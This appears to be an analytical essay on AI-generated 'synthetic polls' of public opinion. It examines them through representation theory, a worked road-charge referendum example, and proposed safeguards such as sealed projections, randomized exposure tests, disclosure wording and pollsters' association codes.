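Political theorists call this view constructivism. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* traces it back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who claimed that a people exists only when a sovereign represents it. Michael Saward's version is less drastic. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as a claim that someone makes, which other people can accept or reject, and not as a fact that an election settles. Such a claim has five parts:

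| Part of the claim | A mayor says the city wants the charge | A firm publishes a figure of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, who puts the claim forward | The mayor | The firm |
| Subject, which stands for the public | The mayor herself | The simulated residents |
| Object, the public as the maker portrays it | A city tired of traffic | A city where 60% support the charge |
| Referent, the actual people | The residents | The residents |
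| Audience | Voters and councillors | Newspaper readers and the council |

The object is a portrait of the referent, and Saward says the two differ as a Rembrandt self-portrait differs from Rembrandt himself. The mayor could have portrayed the residents as commuters who can't afford another bill. If they recognise themselves in the portrait she chose, they may start to see the charge as something that people like them support. But a claim has to draw on ideas that its audience already knows, and even then it can fail. Before the British general election of 2005, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration. According to Saward, the vote largely didn't support that portrayal.

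Disch gives a reason to welcome this kind of leadership. Most people don't know the policy options well enough to give their representatives detailed instructions, and those who organise without being asked tend to be wealthy people protecting their property. Politicians who waited for opinion to form by itself would mostly hear from this wealthy group. She also thinks that people want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative, and that these wants conflict. Representatives have to defer to their constituents' wishes while trying to change those wishes, which she calls the constituency paradox.

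There is a mathematical argument for the same view. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, hold that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that it has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. They give an example with seven voters and three candidates, which works equally well with traffic policies:

- Four residents prefer a road charge to a parking levy, and a parking levy to no change.
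- Two prefer a parking levy to no change, and no change to a road charge.
- One prefers no change to a parking levy, and a parking levy to a road charge.

If the city counts first choices, the road charge wins with four. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the parking levy wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, so anyone who says what these residents want has to choose a rule first.

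### What a percentage claims

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu applied a similar argument to polls in his essay "Public Opinion Does Not Exist". According to Revel and Pénigaud's summary of the criticism that he and others made, pollsters choose which issues to survey and how to word the questions, then combine informed and uninformed answers into one number. A poll on road charging may lead residents to discuss a charge when they would rather have discussed the buses. The "public opinion" that newspapers report did not exist in that form before the poll.

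Bourdieu was equally suspicious of spokespeople. Saward quotes his remark that it is about as true to say the spokesperson creates the group as to say the group creates the spokesperson. In a synthetic poll, the firm supplies the answers as well as the questions.

Bourdieu meant this as a criticism of polls, so it is an awkward defence of projections. It shows that polls are more artificial than they look, but this doesn't make a simulation any better. People also have some control over an ordinary poll, since they can refuse to answer or say they aren't sure.

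The constructivist defence works best for broad claims such as "this city wants cleaner air" and is much weaker for percentages. In the referendum example, 49% of residents would have voted for the charge without the projection, so the firm's figure of 60% was wrong even if the city has no single will. Saward warns against holding political claims to a strict standard of truth, but he accepts that there is always a referent.

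Disch says that the Occupy Wall Street slogan "We are the 99%" was not literally true, but that it accurately diagnosed inequality and mobilised people. Hardly anyone who heard it would have thought that the protesters had carried out a survey. A projection of 60%, by contrast, persuades readers because they think someone measured it. Saward recommends paying special attention when people try to hide that they have constructed the public they describe. Presenting a simulation as a measurement hides this, even if the firm doesn't intend it to.

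Disch uses the Iraq war to distinguish leadership from manipulation. In her account, the American and British leaders had already agreed to invade, then acted as though a search for weapons would decide the matter. She considers this worse than a lie because they staged a process to bring the public along. By the same standard, a council would be manipulating residents if it had already decided on a road charge and commissioned a simulation to make it look as if it had consulted them, even if the simulation's figure was accurate. Heartland Forward's case is milder because it disclosed its simulation, but its word "mandate" still suggests a consultation that never took place.

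### Rivals, objections and removal

Neither Saward nor Disch thinks all shaping of opinion is acceptable. In *Making Representations*, Saward argues that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) measures legitimacy by reflexivity, roughly how well the political system as a whole lets people examine and challenge the ways others represent them.

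A projection that changes opinion must meet conditions beyond acceptance. Otherwise, the firm could create support for the charge and then cite that support as proof that residents had accepted its claim. Three conditions that fit these theories are that people can hear rival claims, object to the claim and remove the person who made it.

Rival claims can undo much of a projection's effect. In the referendum example, publishing 60% raised support from 49% to 50.5%, and the charge passed. Suppose that opponents had published a projection of 40% and that readers had averaged the two figures:

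49 + 0.135 × (50 − 49) ≈ 49.1%

The charge would have failed, but then the result depends on whether opponents can get their own projection into the newspaper. Saward worries that elites with privileged access to the technology for making representative claims can use those claims as weapons. Cheap simulations make access easier, though rivals who use the same model may share its errors. And a reader who sees competing projections of 60% and 40% can only decide which firm to trust, whereas rival candidates would at least tell her why they disagree about the charge.

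Objecting to a percentage is harder than objecting to a politician. Saward imagines a member of the public replying to a claim with "who are you to tell me what I want?" A resident can say this to the mayor. But if she tells the firm that she opposes the charge, she is just one of the 40%, and her objection doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Only another count could do that, and she can't carry one out by herself. If the firm has projected what residents would think after studying the charge, it can dismiss her objection even more easily, by replying that she would change her mind once she knew more.

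The residents can vote out the mayor but not the firm. Its defenders could reply that the council answers for any decision it makes with the firm's help. This resembles what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls anticipatory representation, in which politicians act on what they expect voters to approve of at the next election, not on what they promised at the last one. Such politicians have a reason to change voters' minds before that election. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), she argues that newer forms of representation like this one need standards for deliberation and the political system as a whole, not just for the relationship between one representative and their voters.

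A council that relies on a projection also acts on a forecast of opinion. But anticipatory representatives know that voters will judge them on a fixed date, whereas a projection of what residents would think after studying the charge may never be tested. The election is still a check on the council, although by then the projection may have influenced the voters. Campaign speeches influence them too, and few people think this makes elections worthless. Re-electing the council authorises it to continue but doesn't show that the projection was right.

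### Would you agree with people who had studied the question?

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. Revel and Pénigaud quote his description of the result as the "considered judgement of the public", meaning what the public would think with a better opportunity to consider the issue. Fishkin argues that this judgement has recommending force, meaning that it gives officials and other citizens a reason to take the conclusion seriously, because people like them reached it under good conditions, but doesn't oblige anyone to agree.

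The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to any step from "this is what you would think" to "so you should accept it". Participants in a minipublic change their minds by learning and arguing, which everyone else has not done, so their new opinions no longer reflect what the public thinks. A citizen who adopts their conclusion without knowing the reasons for it is deferring blindly, and she can't tell whether she would have sided with the majority or the minority. Lafont would rather use minipublics to contest decisions and prompt debate than use them to make decisions for people who took no part.

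Feedback from published opinions makes her objection more pressing. Suppose that 49% of residents support the road charge and a real minipublic backs it by 60% to 40%. If residents respond to this result as they would to an ordinary poll, with a slope of 0.135, support rises to 50.5%. The council could then announce that the public agrees with the minipublic's considered judgement, even though the extra 1.5% of residents would have adopted it without deliberating themselves.

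Fishkin's defenders can answer that a recommendation encourages residents to look at the reasons behind it, and that some will. If the panel publishes what it learned, a resident can check the traffic figures and decide for herself, so if she agrees, she isn't just deferring to the panel.

Lafont's objection applies in full when the deliberators are simulated, because residents are still asked to accept a conclusion they did not reach. Most of Fishkin's defence no longer applies, because a simulated panel contains no residents who weighed the arguments and changed their minds. In Wali and Tayyab's test, some models' simulated voters changed their opinions even after irrelevant reading, so it would be hard to recommend their conclusion as the product of good reasons.

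A good track record could restore some of a simulated verdict's force as a recommendation. If simulated panels had predicted the verdicts of many real ones on similar questions, the council would have grounds to expect that a real panel would agree with the next simulation, and could use that simulation much as it would use a weather forecast. But residents would still have nobody to question. They can ask a member of a real minipublic why she changed her mind, and she can answer for what she did. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a language model can generate a plausible justification for almost anything but can't be held responsible for it.

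Revel and Pénigaud note that the organisers of citizens' assemblies choose the experts and often the question. Simulation also doesn't solve this problem, because whoever writes the briefing for a simulated panel has similar power, and there are no participants to complain that the briefing was one-sided.

### Why an AI's account of the public should not be binding

Revel and Pénigaud do see a role for AI in describing what a group thinks. They propose a tool called an AI Reflector, which would ask people for their views in their own words, prompt them to reflect, and summarise where they agree and disagree. The summaries would help a public understand itself. But they argue that nobody should treat the output as a binding decision, even if thousands of real people contribute.

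One of their reasons is interpretability. People can consent to a decision procedure only if they understand it, and they also need to know that everyone else understands it. Almost anyone can follow a count of ballots, but nobody can follow in the same way how a language model turns thousands of comments into a conclusion. A firm's count of 5,000 simulated answers is as simple as a count of ballots, but it is hard to understand how the model produced each answer.

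Another reason is that voters have equal control over the result. Each voter chooses how to express her preference and knows that her vote counts once. Contributors to an AI summary can't verify that the model gave their comments equal weight, and residents have no control over the result of a synthetic poll.

Revel and Pénigaud also worry about deference. If people came to think that an AI knew what they wanted better than they did, they might feel unqualified to resist its conclusions, even if it presented them politely. This is a stronger form of Lafont's concern about minipublics, and they cite her work.

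In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider the question from the perspective of people who lose a decision. Someone who loses a majority vote has seen the procedure and has a reason to accept the result, but someone who loses because of a model's verdict can't inspect the process or even be sure that it would give the same answer again. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should have no role in formal democratic decisions but could strengthen informal public debate.

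The losers can doubt that the projection described a real majority. Because the projection can influence opinion, they can also argue that it helped create the majority that people now cite against them.

### Delegates that their owners can correct

Some of these objections may be weaker if each person controls the AI that speaks for her. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines giving every citizen an AI delegate, trained on her opinions and values, that would read every proposed law and vote on it. She would decide how much freedom the delegate had and could step in to decide any question herself. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who has expertise the client lacks but works on the client's behalf. The delegates would let people take part in far more decisions than they have time to study.

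HABERMOLT, a website where AI agents deliberate for absent users, already gives users such control. Low and colleagues explain that users can edit an opinion their agent has submitted, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it. When a user edits an opinion, the system recalculates the group's result. Low and colleagues contrast this with simulations whose human subjects cannot see or correct what a model attributes to them. A resident can easily tell when her own delegate has misrepresented her, even if she can't refute a projection of 60%.

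But people can correct only what they notice needs correcting. Low and colleagues found that opinions written from an agent's general notes on its user were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a measure where 1 is the maximum. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the researchers suspect that the model's own leanings partly replaced the users'.

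An owner who reads such an opinion is reading a projection of her own views. If an owner leaves it unchanged, the system records the same opinion whether she agreed with it all along, was persuaded by it, or never opened the email.

Lazar and Manuali have two objections to AI representatives that concern changes of mind. The first is that a delegate trained on an initial survey treats its owner's preferences as fixed, which regular editing could largely solve. The second is that the owner never meets the people she disagrees with, so she loses the chance to change her view by seeing the question from their side, and editing can't replace that.

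Projections could also influence the delegates themselves. Lavi expects delegates to get their information mainly from digital media, which she worries people could manipulate. If a newspaper published the 60% figure and the delegates treated it as a reason to support the road charge, the projection could change the result of the vote without changing any resident's opinion.

Lavi worries most about power. Someone would have to build the system centrally and then give up control of it, and she admits that people who seek power rarely do this. Owners could overrule their own delegates, but no owner acting alone could remove the company or government that runs all the delegates.

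### One projection, three uses

Suppose again that the firm projects 60% support for the road charge, when 49% of residents would support it without seeing the projection. How much the error matters depends on what the council does with the figure.

The council can use the projection as advice, reading it alongside surveys, letters and evidence about traffic, then giving its own reasons for its decision. Residents can challenge those reasons, hear the opposition's case and vote the councillors out, so the council can meet the three conditions even though the firm can't. The danger is that the council publishes the figure, sees support rise to 50.5%, and announces that the public has confirmed its decision. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI to rationalise political outcomes afterwards. A useful test is whether the council could still defend the charge if it had never seen the figure.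 If its whole case is that residents want the charge, it has in effect based its decision on the projection alone.

Using projections **to set an agenda** can change opinion even though nobody has to accept the proposals that the council discusses. Suppose the council orders projections for twenty proposals and debates only the three with the highest figures. If all twenty have 50% support and the projections have independent errors with a typical size of 12 points, the top three will show about 68% on average, just by chance. Publishing these figures instead of the correct ones would raise support for the three by about 2.4 points, and the debate might raise it further.

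The other seventeen proposals would get no debate, so residents would have little chance to warm to them or contest their exclusion, and the council would be unlikely to discover its mistake. Bourdieu's criticism of pollsters' power to choose the questions therefore applies to the council too.

Scholars also disagree about the benefits of this use. Lazar and Manuali doubt that democratic politics is short of proposals. Revel and Pénigaud are more hopeful that AI can uncover common ground that parties overlook, but their tool would start from what real people wrote. A council could reduce the risk by using projections only to add proposals to its agenda, not to remove them.

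Now suppose the projection is binding because the council has agreed to introduce any measure that the firm projects a majority would support. The charge goes ahead, although 51% of residents would have voted against it. In the referendum, the projection could change the result only by changing the minds of 1.5% of residents, but under the binding rule it can do so without changing anyone's mind.

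Opinion may then shift to match the decision. Publication raises support to 50.5%, and more residents may come to accept the charge once it is in force, as people did with the new policies that Laurin studied. A later survey finds a majority in favour, so the rule appears to be working. The opponents have lost without a vote, and a current survey would no longer show that they were once the majority.

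A binding rule would also give people a reason to manipulate the projection. If residents knew that the firm's model used letters and posts, supporters and opponents could flood it with them. Lazar and Manuali expect people to try to steer a model with adversarial prompts whenever the stakes are high.

Jan Leike's proposal falls between advice and a binding decision. His button for contesting a chatbot's response would let people object, which they can't do with a synthetic poll. But until someone presses the button, every user gets the simulated minipublic's provisional answer, and people already persuaded by that answer have no reason to contest it.

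## How can projections be tested and used without producing the agreement they report?

Most of the trouble with the road-charge projections comes from checking them too late. The firm compares its figure with a survey or vote held after residents have read the figure, lived with the charge, or both. Several established research techniques can correct this timing, though each has a drawback.

### Asking first

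The simplest safeguard is to survey residents before anyone publishes the projection. This records what residents think before they see the projection and, in the original example, would show the firm's full error of twelve points instead of six.

The record goes out of date as other events change people's minds. It also works properly only for the first projection. If the firm publishes one every month, the people surveyed before October's projection will include some who have read September's.

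Polling people can itself affect their opinions. A resident who has never thought about road charging may form a view to answer the question, then stick to it when the pollster returns. The pollster can avoid this by questioning a new random sample the second time, but then needs more people to detect the same change.

The main objection to checking projections against surveys of real people is that the surveys remove the reason for buying a synthetic poll. Auditing a random sample of projections would cost less. Suppose a firm publishes projections on 200 questions a year, and an independent pollster surveys real people on 20 of them, chosen at random without telling the firm which. If the projections are typically off by 12 points, the 20 surveys would show the firm's average lean to within about five points. That is precise enough to detect a firm that overestimates support by 20 points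 on every question, but not a lean of three points.

### Sealing the figure

A firm can also make its projection and keep it secret until someone has measured opinion:

1. The firm writes down the question, the population, the model and prompts, the projected figure, and how large an error will count as a failure.
2. It deposits the document with an outsider, or publishes a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single digit in the file changes the code. A percentage has so few possible values that someone could try them all, so the firm adds a long random string to the file first.
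3. A separate pollster surveys residents who have not seen the figure.
4. The outsider opens the document and publishes the comparison.

Recording a projection in advance and withholding it until the real result is known protects the test from hindsight and from the projection's influence. Silver Bulletin distrusts a report by Aaru and the consultancy EY partly because nobody had made a prediction ahead of time. In that report, a synthetic estimate twice came closer than a survey to a real-world benchmark. The firm should also define in advance what would count as failure. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's model had Kamala Harris leading in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Aaru's co-founder said afterwards that he was happy enough because the results were "within margin of error", a term Silver Bulletin considers meaningless for AI agents.

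The firm should also name in advance the human survey it will use as a benchmark. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes research led by the London School of Economics and supported by Electric Twin, which sells synthetic polls. The study surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services and found that AI-supported polling could produce results within the range of theirs. A firm that sees all seven results before choosing its benchmark can pick the closest one.

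A firm can also mislead people by choosing which sealed projections to open. If it deposits ten projections with typical errors of 12 points and opens only the most accurate, that one will miss by about 1.4 points on average. The outsider therefore has to announce every deposit and open them all.

Sealing the document doesn't help if the client has already acted on the figure. If the council introduces the charge while the document is still sealed, the people surveyed will already be paying it. A successful test also doesn't mean that the figure will stay correct once residents have read it and reacted.

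If the projection claims to show what residents would think after studying the charge, the document has to stay sealed until a real minipublic has finished deliberating. This version of the test is the most expensive because it requires a minipublic.

### Keeping it from a random group

Residents who miss a published projection are a poor guide to what people would think without it, because they probably follow the news less than others and may differ in many other ways. To avoid this problem, a news site could show the projection to a randomly chosen half of its registered readers, and a pollster could question both halves. The difference between the halves' answers estimates the projection's effect.

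The difficulty is the number of people this takes. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

p is the level of support and d is the shift to be detected, both as proportions. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. When support is near 50%, the formula becomes roughly 3.92 ÷ d².

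| Shift in support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 3.7 points | about 2,870 |
| 1.6 points | about 15,300 |
| 0.8 points | about 61,300 |

A projection that is twelve points too high would shift opinion by 1.6 points if the slope is 0.135 and by 3.7 points if it is 0.31. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people.

Ordinary polls are far too small to reliably detect a 1.6-point shift in opinion caused by a projection. Two polls of 1,000 people, one before the projection is published and one after, would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. Random sampling alone could easily make the two polls differ by four points, and real polls have other errors as well. The British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, requires its members to state the likely size of these errors when they report voting intentions. Judging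 by recent general elections, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within four points of the poll's estimate, and a 2 in 3 chance that it is within two.

If the same pollster questions two random groups in the same way, most of its systematic errors cancel out when the groups are compared, which is an advantage over comparing separate polls. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand also reduces the required sample from 15,300 to about 5,500, if people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8. However, being asked beforehand may make people stick to their first answers.

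Conversation between the groups makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose half of the group that didn't see the article hears the figure from friends or colleagues and reacts just as readers did. The difference between the groups falls from 1.6 points to 0.8, so the researchers need 61,300 people in each. Their estimate of unexposed opinion is also 0.8 points too high. Removing everyone who heard the figure would probably make the groups less comparable, because those people are likely to talk about politics more than the rest.

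Withholding the figure from whole towns would reduce this problem, since most conversations happen locally. But neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview in a town adds less information. With 100 interviews per town and a correlation of 0.02 between neighbours' answers, the number of people needed roughly triples:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

Detecting a 1.6-point shift would then take about 46,000 people in each group, spread over about 460 towns. No city council could run a study that large, and most national governments probably couldn't either.

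### Publishing the response slope

It is much easier to measure the slope in an experiment and publish it with the figure. Showing one group a figure of 20% and another 80% creates a 60-point difference, five times as large as a 12-point error. If the slope is constant, the effect is also five times as large, and about 600 people in each group are enough to detect it.

Anyone who knows the slope can work backwards from later support:

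unexposed support = later support − slope × (published figure − what people believed before)

In the referendum example, residents believed that support for the charge was 49% before the firm published its projection of 60%, and 50.5% then voted for it. With a slope of 0.135, the formula gives 49% support without the projection. Rothschild and Malhotra's margin of error allows a slope from about 0.06 to 0.21, which gives support between 48.2% and 49.8%. The charge would have lost without the projection at any slope in that range.

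The answer depends heavily on the last term, what residents already believed about each other's support. If they had already believed that 60% supported the charge, they would have learned nothing new from the projection, and the 50.5% would have been their opinion without seeing it. A firm that publishes a slope should therefore also survey what people believed about each other beforehand.

A slope from one experiment may not apply to another question, or to a city where everyone reads the figure at once and discusses it. Publishing the slope may change it, because readers who learn that such figures tend to move people's opinions toward them might resist. A later estimate would have to allow for that. Campaigners could also use the slope to calculate how much support a false figure would bring them.

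### What to print beside the number

These safeguards protect the people who check a projection. Most readers will only see a headline and a sentence or two, so the wording matters to them more. A notice for the road charge might read:

> No residents answered this question. An AI model estimated that 58% would support the charge, 30% would oppose it and 12% would be unsure. Nine in ten of the firm's past estimates were within 20 points of a real survey. This estimate expires at the end of 1 March.

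The first sentence is the most important because the value of a percentage depends on its source. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), co-chaired by David Rothschild, who ran the poll experiment with Malhotra, has written model wording for synthetic responses. The example in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) begins with the statement that the results "are based on 500 synthetic responses". This is accurate, but it doesn't state outright that no people responded, so a hurried reader may picture 500 people. It also seems to conflict with their own advice against reporting the number of AI instances, which they think is little help to readers in judging quality.

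Their wording also states that synthetic responses cannot produce a margin of error. The usual formula would give a simulation of 5,000 residents a margin of 1.4 points, but that formula measures the error from sampling people at random, and the firm hasn't sampled anyone. It would be more honest to report a range based on past errors, like the British Polling Council's. If the errors have a typical size of 12 points and follow a normal curve, nine in ten will fall within about 20 points, and the 58% becomes "between 38% and 78%", which shows readers that the firm doesn't know which side is ahead.

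Newspapers may leave the range out. The survey statistician Patrick Sturgis told the UK Parliament that clients generally commission polls to produce news, which creates pressure against reporting that little has changed. Speakers at a polling event summarised by the British Polling Council (2025) worried that journalists often present modelled projections of constituency results as certainties, and that this can inappropriately influence voters. The words "no residents answered" would be safer in the same sentence as the percentage than in a separate note that a newspaper can drop.

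Printing the opposing and undecided shares shows readers that people disagree. But simulated respondents rarely say they're unsure, so a firm would have to estimate the undecided share from surveys that asked real people similarly unfamiliar questions.

If a notice gives reasons alongside the projected number, residents can check claims such as what the charge would pay for. Reasons can also change more minds than the number does, so a notice with three arguments for the charge and none against would increase the projection's influence. Including arguments from both sides, with sources, would reduce this risk. No experiment has tested whether any of these changes alters the response slope for an AI projection.

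### What pollsters' associations require

In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to deal with AI. Members should no longer use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for data created by AI. They must report the number of human responses, acknowledge the limitations of their AI tools, and explain how they generated any artificial responses. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists the last of these as a new requirement.

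Three months earlier, Heartland Forward had published its simulation as a "Maternal Health Poll", a title the new wording would rule out. The code would also affect samples that mix people and AI. In March 2026, according to Silver Bulletin, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 human respondents. Under the new rules, a member doing the same would have to report 373 human responses and make clear that the other 114 participants were not human.

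AAPOR also requires members to disclose any information they gave respondents before a question if it might have influenced the answers. A pollster who shows people a projection before asking their opinion must therefore disclose it. But the rule doesn't cover a projection that respondents read in the newspaper. The disclosure rules concern how researchers produced a figure, and don't require anyone to measure how the figure later affected opinion.

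A British Polling Council rule would help with another problem, clients who commission many simulations and publish the best one. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* lets clients keep private polls confidential, but once a client makes a result public, the polling company must release the details within two working days or supply them on request. If other findings cast doubt on the published ones, the company must release those too.

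The British Polling Council's rule on releasing related questions has worked at least once. After a minister quoted one finding from a government survey, someone asked for the other questions on the same subject, and the department released them when the council's president wrote to explain the rules. The case is recorded in an earlier set of minutes published alongside the council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025). At the 2025 meeting, several members objected to having to release related questions, while another warned of clients "lying by omission". The president said that the rules had not kept pace with events, and a member later suggested that a redraft should consider AI. The council's overview of its rules doesn't mention AI and assumes throughout that a poll involves interviews.

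ESOMAR, the international market research association, and the International Chamber of Commerce share a code that has long required researchers to give the public enough information to judge published findings. The 2026 edition of ISO 20252, the research industry's international standard, added provisions on AI and automation, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*.

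Polling associations can discipline their members, but they have little power over newspapers or outsiders. PoliticsHome reports that in September 2026, three polls JL Partners had conducted for Reform UK appeared in the Times and the Telegraph with no mention of the party. The British Polling Council requires published findings to name the client. A month earlier, an organisation had admitted inventing polls as a "short-term social experiment". AAPOR (2026) condemned it, but by then at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had shared the figures. Aggregators can protect their averages by refusing such polls, and 50+1 has a policy of not collecting synthetic polls.

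### Bans before elections

Some countries try to prevent late influence by banning the publication of polls shortly before a vote. Italy bans it for the last fifteen days before a vote, and France bans it on the day of the vote and the day before. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban in 1998, partly because requiring pollsters to disclose their methods would have restricted free expression less.

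A ban protects voters from misleading figures that nobody has time to correct, but it also keeps accurate ones from them. Voters still have the last poll published before the ban, however old it is, and parties can still commission private polls. A ban can also favor some parties over others. In the research on India that Lammers and colleagues cite, trailing parties did better where polls were available, so a ban there may have helped the leading parties.

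Synthetic polls would make a ban harder to enforce. A law can stop a newspaper from printing a projection, but any voter can ask a chatbot who is going to win and get a projection that no regulator sees.

The British rules for official statistics are less drastic. The UK Statistics Authority's *Policy on publishing official statistics on polling days* (2017) describes a release schedule announced twelve months ahead. The schedule continues during election campaigns but is meant to keep bulletins of significant public interest off polling day. The Authority's *Publishing official statistics on polling days* (2018) keeps the pre-announced schedule and justifies caution on the practical grounds that data are difficult to communicate clearly on the day of a national vote. Fixed dates would also suit projections. If a firm announces in January that it will publish on the first Monday of each month,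 it can't hold back a favourable figure until the week of a referendum.

### Expiry dates and real votes

A projection can go out of date because opinion changes or because the model does. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, gave the same prompts to three versions of GPT-3.5 released between June 2023 and January 2024. The model rated how harmful various claims might be to certain groups, sometimes in the role of a man or a woman. Its ratings changed significantly between versions on several divisive topics. They changed slightly even for harmless statements such as "A circle is round", on which public opinion could not have changed. These models are old, but Rothschild and colleagues warn that providers still retrain and update models without notice.

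A projection could expire when a fixed date passes, when the firm changes its model, or when something happens that might change people's minds, such as a rise in bus fares. To show whether its model has changed, the firm has to keep the kind of records that the research company Verian recommends, including prompts, model identifiers and timestamps. Renewing a projection should require new answers from people. Otherwise, a firm could run the same model again and call the result current.

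Expiry limits what a council may cite, but people may still remember the figure, and a later model may learn it from old web pages. A resident who came to support the charge because of the 58% won't necessarily stop supporting it on 1 March.

The stricter limit is that no projection should bind anyone until real people have answered. Verian argues that decisions with a major impact or a high budget require a survey of real people. Verian sells such surveys, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. However, surveys are fairly imprecise when opinion is closely divided. With 1,000 respondents and support near 50%, the margin of error is about three points, so a council would need a result of at least 53% to be reasonably sure of a majority.

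A vote has no sampling error and gives the decision an authority that a survey can't. But it doesn't undo the projection's influence. In the referendum example, the charge passed only because residents had read the firm's figure. A council that wants both authority and a fair test should test the projection with a survey before it is published, then use the vote only to authorize the decision.

A trial period before the vote creates a different problem. Residents would learn how the charge affects traffic, which is a good reason to change their minds. But if Laurin is right, some would also view the charge more favorably within days simply because it had started. A survey just before the trial would at least record what they thought before the charge began.

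### Secrecy and publicity

Keeping a projection sealed prevents it from influencing residents, but if the council acts on it, opponents of the charge can't point out that the question was slanted or the model out of date. Publishing the figure lets them object, but also exposes them to its influence.

Secrecy isn't harmless for opinion either. Where residents underestimate support for the charge, hiding an accurate projection leaves their mistake in place.

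The firm can resolve part of the conflict by keeping only the number secret, and only for a while. It could publish the question, the client, the method and the opening date on the day it deposits the document. Residents could then criticise the wording and the choice of model before they knew which side the result favoured, which would make their criticism less partisan. The council would not decide on the charge until the pollster had finished the survey and the outsider had published both figures together.

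Even under this arrangement, announcing the question tells residents that the council is considering a charge, which may start them arguing. Someone may also leak the figure, so the outsider should be ready to publish the method and any survey results immediately. The survey will also influence people once it is published, although it is less likely than an unchecked projection to mislead them about their neighbours' opinions.

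Some projections are needed too quickly for a survey. Under Jan Leike's proposal, a chatbot would have to answer a user's contested question within minutes. The operator could publish the simulated debates and give a random share of users a neutral answer instead of the simulated minipublic's verdict, then compare the two groups' opinions later. It would need to tell users that it makes such comparisons and let them decline. Most pollsters can't recruit two groups of 15,300 people, but a service with millions of users could do so easily.
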